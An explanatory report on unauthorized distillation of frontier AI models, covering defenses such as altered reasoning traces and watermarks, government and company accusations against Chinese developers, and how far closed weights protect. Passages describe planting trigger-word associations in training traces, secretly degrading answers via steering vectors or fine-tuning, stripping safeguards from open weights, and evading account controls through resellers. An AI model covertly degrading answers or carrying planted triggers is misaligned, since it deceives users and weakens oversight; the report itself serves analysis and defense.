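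They found the same with two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They had obtained both models' full traces for comparison through a weakness that they reported to the companies. They could not compare rebuilt material from a third model, Gemini Flash 3.6, with its full traces because Google had already fixed the weakness. All three companies approved publication of the results.

This is probably because reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success to build on, and training on rough traces can be enough for the student to achieve one. Errors the student picked up from the traces get no reward, so they fade.

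All these experiments used mathematics problems and students with at most 3 billion weights, and the researchers avoided the companies' strongest models. Real distillers train far larger students, often for programming and long tasks. Javaheri and colleagues expect the results to carry over, since a summary reveals the same information whatever the size of the student, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown this. Whether a summary is enough may depend on the task. A mathematics solution often depends on one or two ideas that fit in a sentence, whereas an agent's work on a large program may depend on hundreds of small decisions that a summary leaves out. They also didn't test trace rewriting or reformulation, so it's unknown whether those would still work after reinforcement learning.

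### Is whatever helps a reader bound to help a student?

Javaheri and colleagues conclude from their results that a distiller can turn an altered answer back into something like the original if it contains the same information. If it contains less, both the distiller and the customer are worse off. A request for the steps of a proof looks the same whether it comes from a mathematician at work or a rival collecting data. If the model's owner leaves out steps, the mathematician gets a worse product and can switch to another company. So a defense that treats each answer separately and covers every subject will either fail to keep the information from distillers or annoy customers.

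The argument that altering the form of an answer gives no lasting protection seems right, despite Ding and colleagues' results. Their altered traces kept nearly all the information and still lowered students' scores by several points, but the students lacked a convenient order and tone, which a distiller might restore with another model. Restoring them takes extra work and can introduce errors, so the protection may still have some value. The extra work might deter a small group, though a rival with plenty of computing power may hardly notice it.

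The argument has less force in a single domain. It assumes that withholding information would drive customers away, which is true for most subjects. But in a few, such as finding ways to break into computer systems, a company may decide that turning away some legitimate users is worth it, as Anthropic did when Claude Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to collect cyber training data. Javaheri and colleagues accept this exception and call the trade-off sensible. The approach works because the company withholds the information from both readers and students. A company can't withhold general reasoning in the same way, because nearly every useful answer displays it. To protect general reasoning, Javaheri and colleagues put more hope in examining many related requests together than in altering single answers.

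### Altering answers in secret

A company could avoid harming ordinary customers by altering only the answers it gives to suspected distillers. The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI recommend this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which advises US companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected malicious distillation to make it less effective. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the agencies mean this for requests that a company judges malicious with high confidence, and that the user wouldn't be told.

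Dao and colleagues' defense is a small add-on trained to correct the teacher's token scores so that the answers teach a student less. A single number between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the correction applies, and at 0 the customer gets the original model. A company could in principle raise the number for one account and leave it at 0 for everyone else.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that each false alarm leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. The share of flagged accounts that belong to such customers depends on how rare distillers are. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the other accounts. It would flag 999 innocent customers, who would be more than nine in ten of the people getting altered answers. To bring that share down to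 one in ten, "high confidence" would have to mean something like flagging only about one innocent account in 10,000.

The harm to each of them depends on the method. A customer who gets a correct solution with its conclusions in an unusual order loses little. A customer who gets answers altered by antidistillation sampling at a strong setting may put a wrong number in a budget or a bug in a program, and would reasonably assume the model had made an ordinary mistake. If a company blocks an account openly, the customer can complain or go elsewhere. Secret alteration removes both options, along with the company's best chance of discovering that its detector was wrong.

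Ordinary users may also be less likely than distillers to notice secret changes to answers. The agencies themselves say that Chinese companies use sophisticated checks on answer quality to detect countermeasures. A distiller that scores thousands of answers is much more likely to notice a small decline in quality than someone who asks a few questions a day.

Anthropic has already used hidden alterations for a related purpose, to hinder the use of Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's description of these safeguards from June, three months before the agencies gave their advice. The safeguards make the model less effective at such work by changing the prompt, applying steering vectors or lightly fine-tuning the model, and users can't see them. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic,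 from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It said its measures against distillation, by contrast, would be visible to users.

### Marks that show up later

A model owner that can't prevent distillation may still want to prove that it happened. One way is to watermark the answers by adding a pattern that readers won't notice but the owner can detect later. Common watermarks slightly shift the teacher's choice of words, so that certain tokens appear more often than they would by chance. This catches a distiller only if the student learns the pattern and reproduces it in its own text. Ma and colleagues say that most watermarks of this kind force the owner to choose between missing some students that were trained on the answers and flagging some that weren't, and that even a small rate of false alarms lets a distiller claim that its own case is one of them.

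A fingerprint, in the usual sense, marks the model instead of its answers. It helps an owner recognize its model after someone else has fine-tuned it, which mainly concerns companies that release their weights under a restrictive license. A student trained only on the teacher's text contains none of the teacher's weights, so the owner of a closed model has to rely on marks in the text.

Ma and colleagues also use their rewriting method to plant an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target. For instance, the rewriting model might insert a link between an odd phrase and an unrelated word into many traces. A student that trains on enough of these traces learns the link. The teacher's owner can then test a suspected student, without access to its weights, by prompting it with the phrase and checking whether it produces the word. A model that had never trained on the owner's answers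 would almost never produce the word, and in the experiments a few questions were enough to identify students with essentially no false alarms.

Ding and colleagues' altered traces are easy to recognize because they contain little self-talk. Words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" made up 2.9% of the original traces and 0.4% of the altered ones. Counting these words identified 88.3% of the altered traces and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. A lack of self-talk is much weaker evidence against a particular developer than a planted association, because anyone might clean up their training data in the same way.

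Javaheri and colleagues warn that methods based on subtle patterns in text often fail once someone rephrases it. An association between two ideas may survive rephrasing better than a pattern of word frequencies, but a distiller that rebuilds every trace from a summary could still lose the association. Even an intact mark proves only that the teacher's text reached the student. The developer might have collected that text through fraudulent accounts, bought it in a data set, or picked it up from web pages where customers had posted the model's answers.

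## How much have developers used rivals' answers?

Nearly everything the public knows about unauthorized distillation comes from the companies that own the teacher models and from the US government. They rely mainly on records of who sent the requests, not on traces in the finished student models. These records are strong evidence that several Chinese developers collected very large numbers of answers from Claude. There is hardly any direct evidence of how much those answers improved the developers' own models.

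### From R1 to the joint advisory

The first prominent accusation concerned DeepSeek-R1. Soon after its launch in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). The same month, White House AI adviser David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence", according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

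OpenAI repeated the charge on February 12, 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, Taipei Times (2026) reported. In a passage quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI more cautiously called its evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" at distillation. Attempts to collect answers can fail, and a company may never use the answers it collects in a model it releases.

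Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognized the campaign in real time and protected Gemini's reasoning. It blamed companies and researchers around the world but named none.

Anthropic gave much more detail eleven days later. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resellers that ran large networks of such accounts. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five. The daily averages below assume that the counts for Alibaba and Moonshot cover all 92 days from May to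 July:

| Anthropic's report | Developer | Exchanges, at least | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | – |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | – |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July 2026 | 250,000 |
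| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |

The totals are a poor guide to how intensely each developer was collecting answers. Moonshot's September total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. DeepSeek's count also rose about eightyfold between the two reports. DeepSeek may have collected more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Outsiders can't tell which, because the February figures don't include time spans.

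SenseTime and MiniMax were the two developers without counts in September. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a reselling service, apparently to collect its customers' conversations.

The White House also made an accusation between the two reports. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes these entities as mostly based in China. The memorandum named no company, but a State Department cable soon named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

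The fullest government account is the joint advisory that the NSA, CISA, and FBI published on September 8, 2026, which WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists as AA26-251A. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

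That is much less than Anthropic reported for Alibaba alone. The agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, so their information may predate the campaign that Anthropic measured.

### How the accusers know

Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata, and shared infrastructure to identify the developers named in its February report. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its public product plans. The company redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

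Evidence like this can identify a company convincingly, but Anthropic has published its conclusions without the logs. Shared resellers make it harder to tell which company sent a request. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it attributed each request to a company.

It's even harder to check how developers used the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used them to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The owner of a teacher model ordinarily sees requests and answers, but not a rival's training runs. Anthropic may have seen more than that, because Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal tools for developing models, and SenseTime used it to write a distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training.

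The joint advisory is only partly independent confirmation. The agencies cover four American companies' models and may have their own intelligence, but they also repeat Anthropic's February account of MiniMax's 24-hour switch. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies also cite industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, and that they present no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

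Parts of the advisory are puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which had been released by mid-2025, and they date R1 to early 2025. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. These oddities are a reason not to rely on any single claim in the advisory, though they don't undermine its whole case.

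### The replies

The day after the advisory came out, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The spokesperson also accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly, and said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

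PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusation "pure slander". In September the embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, called the new allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web adds that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reported that DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo in February either.

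The ministry called the accusations groundless, which would mean the companies didn't do what the agencies describe. But it also called distillation normal practice, in which case they may well have done it. Xinhua reports no answer to the charge about fraudulent accounts.

The complaint about double standards has some basis. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used data written by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. But Moonshot had released Kimi openly, and Thinking Machines could lawfully train on its answers, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid such use of their models' answers. The comparison with the American companies' own training data is more uncomfortable. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and media organizations are suing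 these companies, alleging that they trained on their work illegally.

The accusers also have commercial reasons to stress the problem. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those limits, because developers need chips to distill at scale and because rivals' progress partly reflects copied abilities instead of independent innovation. That could be true, but Anthropic also has an interest in policymakers believing it.

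### What an exchange is worth

DeepSeek trained its six R1 students on 800,000 samples. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of that number. The 151 million attributed to Alibaba, if taken at face value, are almost 190 times the number of samples DeepSeek used.

The comparison is misleading because an exchange isn't a training example. Anthropic doesn't define "exchange", but it presumably means one request and one reply. A software agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish a job, and the student's developer would normally keep the whole run as one example. If each run took 50 exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would make about 3 million runs. If half failed their tests and Alibaba threw them away, about 1.5 million would be left, roughly twice DeepSeek's sample count instead of 190 times.

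Many exchanges were also never going to become training examples. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Another developer used over 12,000 requests to test ways to extract Claude's reasoning, and most of them failed. Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days and passed off the replies as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. Any it didn't save would have given its customers better answers without helping to train Kimi.

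The counts could also be too low. They cover only the use of Anthropic's own models that Anthropic detected and attributed. A developer that buys transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did, gets training data without sending any requests itself.

Tokens might be a better measure than exchanges. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February report, Nathan Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, an open model whose fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, and thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable. The data the two companies collected could therefore have improved their models meaningfully.

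Under the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, three to seven times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to pretrain each of their models. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert estimates that fine-tuning sets contain around a million prompts. Either Alibaba's exchanges were much shorter than Lambert assumed, or Alibaba used only a small part of them for fine-tuning.

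Small counts are just as hard to interpret. Lambert thought 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, which is plausible for a company that already had a strong reasoning model and the means to train another. But Muennighoff and colleagues used only 1,000 well-chosen examples to close most of the gap between a student and its teacher on one mathematics test. The effect depends on which abilities the student lacks and whether the answers supply them, which can't be determined from the number of exchanges. Lambert also made that estimate before Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek.

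### Core or supplement?

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy, and they base this conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because the answers may cost very little, which would make millions of them worth collecting even if they helped only slightly. By the agencies' own account, the companies share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and gray-market resellers charge a fraction of the official price.

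The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But they don't estimate what the data were worth, so their objection doesn't show how much the data contributed.

Lambert doesn't think distillation is crucial to what Chinese companies achieve after pretraining. One reason is that a teacher's answers are hard to use. Researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a certain teacher's output, as Guha and colleagues did with some teachers. Another reason is that the best models now depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts. Generating them takes most of the computing, and a developer can't buy them from a rival.

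In the later post, Lambert describes distillation as useful but limited. It gets reasoning started during fine-tuning, and it probably helps most when a model enters a field where American companies are far ahead, such as the research-level physics problems of the CritPt benchmark. Developers then go through a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks distillation mattered more before companies scaled up that last stage.

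Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, takes a similar view and adds that American companies do much the same thing with people. They pay experts in mathematics, medicine and finance to solve tasks and write down their reasoning, then train on the results. Chinese companies could hire experts too, and Beren suspects they prefer models mainly because models are cheaper and less trouble. Both writers have a stake in the practice, since Lambert builds open models partly from other models' answers, and Beren says that Beren's own company, Zyphra, also distills.

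Beren's best evidence is DeepSeek's experiment with reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces. It shows that a company with a strong base model can make a lot of progress without a rival's reasoning. A teacher matters more for a weaker base model, as DeepSeek found when its 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did much better by learning from R1 than by reinforcement learning alone. Other models' reasoning is also now widespread on the internet, so a developer may train on it in pretraining without ever asking a rival's model for an answer. Beren raises this complication about a Microsoft model, but it applies more widely.

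These results suggest that losing access would affect companies differently. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some Chinese developers, with independent ones hurt more than large technology companies that have plenty of their own data. If that's right, "core" may be accurate for some of the six companies but not for Alibaba, even though Alibaba collected by far the most.

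Kratsios conceded in the April White House memorandum that models made through unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", Asia Times reported. He said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. His concession doesn't contradict the agencies, since a student model can depend heavily on its teacher and still perform worse. But it means the US government isn't claiming that anyone has copied a frontier model outright.

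The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Kratsios made a similar accusation in June. Lambert replies that Fable 5 came too late to have likely affected Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't settle the dispute, but it gives the agencies little support. It describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed mostly at the Opus models, and says that only one of its distillation cases, apparently Zhipu's, involved Fable. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but they haven't published it.

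A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with a rival's answers and once without, and then give both versions the same reinforcement learning. Only the accused companies could run it at full scale, and they have no reason to publish the result. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who want the US government to sanction the companies, call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed". Lambert describes distillation as a useful start. On the public evidence, that account fits the large companies better than the agencies' account, mainly because experiments with reinforcement learning support it, while the agencies offer only volume.

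### Graders, task writers and cleaners

A company that uses reinforcement learning can still depend on its rivals. The model being trained has to generate its own attempts, but a rival's model can set the tasks and grade the results.

In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against written criteria, so that the scores could serve as rewards. Suppose a student model writes eight solutions to a problem and Claude scores each one. This takes eight exchanges with Claude, and the student learns to produce what Claude scores highly without training on any text Claude wrote. Altering or hiding Claude's reasoning would do little to prevent this, because the student's developer needs only the scores.

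By September, Anthropic was describing many such uses. Zhipu had Claude judge other models' answers, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi used it to rebuild the software environments from recorded coding sessions, turn long conversations into cleaner examples, and play both the programmer and the assistant in invented conversations. Alibaba used it to help develop reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and is scored.

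Beren argues that the hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied environments that the model can't cheat and making the scoring reliable, and that companies have to develop these skills themselves. If Anthropic's account is right, some companies were getting Claude's help with this work. The help may have been ordinary, since programmers all over the world use Claude to write software. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the finished work came from it. But it would still be a real contribution from a rival's model that a comparison of training examples would not show.

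Lambert doubts that grading by Claude has mattered much. Spreading requests over so many accounts would make Claude extremely awkward to use as a live grader during training, and the strongest models cost too much to use this way. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was more likely running a small experiment or preparing a first version of an internal model. These objections are weaker against task-writing, because a developer pays for a task and its tests once and can then reuse them in many training runs without contacting the rival again.

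Cleaning data is the easiest of these services to replace. Lambert describes most distillation as harmless work of this kind, which uses a large number of tokens to refine existing text into a few good training examples. Although one model usually does it best, many companies' models can do it, so a developer that lost access to Claude could switch to another model and accept somewhat worse data.

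## How far do closed weights and closed training data still protect?

Even 100 million answers from a closed model don't give a developer the model itself. Closed weights protect whatever the answers don't show, and closed training data hides where the model's abilities came from, but neither protects skills that customers can see the model use. For those skills, keeping the weights and data closed mainly delays rivals, and recent estimates of the delay range from about four to ten months.

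### What each secret protects

Closed weights prevent exact copying. A student can copy only what the collected answers convey, while anyone with the weights has the whole model, including abilities no customer has seen. For example, a teacher might contain knowledge of a flaw in a widely used program but refuse every question about it. Someone with the weights could probably extract that knowledge with a little more training. A student trained on the teacher's other answers can't copy knowledge that none of them contains, although it might learn to reason well enough to find the flaw itself.

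Closed weights also keep a model's safeguards in place. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, made a similar point about an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2. People who run a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. A customer of a closed model has to defeat refusals and classifiers one request at a time. The company can fix the weakness and close the account, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

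Keeping the training data closed hides its sources, their proportions, and the developer's filters. A rival can do without much of this, because it can collect its own pretraining text from the public internet and fine-tune on the teacher model's answers. Guha and colleagues' student model more than quadrupled its score on a mathematics competition without any of the data that had made its teacher good at mathematics.

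A closed model's answers replace only part of its training data. They contain the facts that someone thought to ask about, and they don't show which experiments failed or how the developer built its reinforcement learning tasks. A rival can have a closed model write new tasks and tests, as Anthropic says Zhipu did, but the rival then has to find out for itself which ones work.

Keeping training data secret also shuts out people who don't want to copy the model. Outsiders can't check whether a developer removed material on a dangerous subject before pretraining, and an author who suspects that a company trained on a particular book can't search the data for it.

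### Four levels of access

What a distiller can obtain depends mostly on who is allowed to use the model:

| Who has access | What a would-be distiller can obtain | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with the weights released | The model itself, every token probability, full reasoning traces, and abilities that further training can bring out | The training data and recipe, unless the developer publishes them |
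| Any customer of a public service | Answers that pass the filters, usually a summary of the reasoning, and help with grading, writing tasks and cleaning data | The weights, blocked answers, and knowledge that the model never displays |
| Vetted users only | Nothing directly, but possibly answers from a stolen account or a customer who resells them | The same things, plus most answers |
| The developer's own staff | Nothing from the model unless somebody leaks or steals it, though its abilities may reach the developer's public models | Nearly everything |

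Releasing a model's weights makes distillation largely unnecessary, since anyone who wants the model's abilities can start from the model itself. The danger then depends on what the model can do after someone has trained it for harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers tested this by trying to make the open-weight model gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems.

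The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. The researchers concluded that releasing it would do little new harm.

This kind of test is much better than asking the finished model dangerous questions, because it anticipates what a hostile user would do. But the result applies only to the model tested, and a stronger one could fail. Comparing each release with existing open models also lets risk build up in small steps. If ten developers each release a model two points better than the last, each improvement looks marginal, but the best open model ends up 20 points better than before.

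The evidence on vetted access comes from Mythos, a group of Anthropic models that the general public can't use. Anthropic said in September that all the distillation campaigns it had identified since February targeted its generally available models, and that it had not observed any attempt on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This is what one would expect if restricting access keeps distillers out, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic can report only the attempts it detects. Also, only one of those campaigns involved Claude Fable, which the public could use. Most distillers may have found the older Opus models good enough, in which case they would have left Mythos alone even if anyone could buy it.

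Restricting Mythos also didn't stop a rival from reaching a similar ability. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI company reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release. Anthropic says Zhipu turned to less guarded American models to learn these skills. A company that restricts its best model protects that model's answers, but others may reach a similar ability by training on a weaker model's answers and doing their own reinforcement learning.

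Vetted access can leak too. Anthropic says resellers often use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, and an approved customer's credentials could also be stolen. A small leak might be enough to transfer a narrow skill, given what Muennighoff and colleagues achieved with 1,000 examples. But a few hundred approved organizations are easier to monitor than millions of strangers, so a distiller who needs millions of answers would have trouble hiding among them.

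If a company keeps a model for internal use, outsiders never see its answers, but its capabilities can still reach them indirectly if the company uses it to generate training data for the models it sells. A rival that distills one of those public models then obtains part of what that model learned from the internal one. The drawback of keeping a model internal is that nobody outside the company can use or examine it.

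The US government briefly placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifted them at the end of June. Uren (2026) writes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively prevented everyone from using the models.

### Why a student may lack its teacher's safeguards

A developer that trains a student model on a teacher's useful solutions doesn't get the teacher's refusals or classifiers. It also doesn't get the account monitoring, bans and identity checks, which are part of the teacher company's service. It has to build all of these safeguards again. If it then releases the student's weights, users can remove any safeguards trained into the model and run it without the others.

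Distillation doesn't transfer the original model's safeguards, so developers don't need to strip them out, though some may do so. The White House memorandum of April 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, says that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models".

Kimi K3 looks like an example. The White House accuses Moonshot of building it by distilling Fable. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not block work on exploits or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

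But Moonshot could have trained K3 to refuse, and a developer can neglect that training even if it has never used a rival's answers. NIST found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, even though Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude too. The developer's own effort probably matters more than the source of its training data.

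### How much time does closure buy?

The most recent measurement, from October 16, 2026, is in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its general index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

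Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long series of steps and small errors add up.

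US government testers put DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models* combined results from 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private figures are probably more accurate. The October figure is not good evidence that the cyber gap has widened again since the British measurement, because the two organizations used different tests.

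None of these figures measures how much distillation shortens the lag. Open-weight developers also do their own research, and some would keep up fairly well without a rival's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 trailed the leading American models so widely at building exploits. CAISI, the American testing center, scored K3 at 32% on the exploit benchmark, which was still better than GLM-5.2. The distillation explanation is a guess, since nobody has tested a version of K3 trained without a rival's answers. If it is right, a distilled model could match its teacher on common tasks but fall short on rare, difficult ones.

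The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones is useful only if defenders use it. Suppose a closed model can find a new class of software flaw, and software makers need three months to fix it everywhere. A six-month lag leaves them a margin of three months, and a four-month lag leaves them one. Shortening the lag by a third therefore cuts the margin by two thirds. If the fixes take a year, neither lag is long enough. The British institute warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

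### Finding distillers among the customers

A distiller can make each of its accounts look ordinary by spreading its requests over many of them. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot spread the customer requests it relayed to Claude over 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day. In Alibaba's campaign, according to an earlier count reported by Uren, more than 25,000 accounts produced 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, or roughly 25 per account per day. A programmer working with an AI agent can easily send more than that.

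Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts and tries to trace a whole group to one organization, so that it can act against all of them together. A simplified calculation shows why grouping helps. Suppose a detector gives every account a suspicion score, and that a distiller's accounts score higher on average by d standard deviations, the usual measure of how much accounts differ from one another. In a group of n accounts, of which the distiller uses a share f, the group's average score stands out by about

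f × d × √n

standard deviations, provided that the accounts vary independently. If d is 0.1, nobody could pick out a single account. But a group of 2,500 accounts stands out by 5 standard deviations if the distiller uses all of them, which would almost never happen by chance. If the distiller uses only a tenth of them, the group stands out by just 0.5, and the difference is lost in ordinary variation.

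Resellers create the second situation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and deliberately mixed distillation with unrelated requests. An AI company can ban such a network for reselling without proving that anyone used it for distillation, but the network's customers may soon return. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another pool.

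Detection is even harder when a developer buys transcripts of other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did. Those people were using Claude for their own work, so their requests wouldn't look like an attempt to collect training data.

Identity checks make each account more expensive to obtain. Anthropic can require one when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. A check establishes who opened the account, but someone else can receive the answers. According to Uren, gray-market intermediaries make fake IDs, and when those don't work, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the check in person. Despite the checks, users in China can buy access at up to 70% to 90% below official prices.

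Companies could also share what they know. Chinese developers share resellers and switch between American models, so a network that one company has identified may well be active at another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google coordinate to some extent through the Frontier Model Forum. But they share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

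That article argues that narrow sharing, such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks, would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will block it until the government issues guidance. American antitrust agencies issued such guidance for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress wrote it into law the next year. Doing the same here looks like the easiest improvement available. It would do little about transcripts passed between other companies, but it could stop a network banned by one company from moving to another.

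### What governments can add

In the April memorandum, the White House promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI in September carried out part of the first promise. Uren is scathing about the last one because the White House promised only to explore measures.

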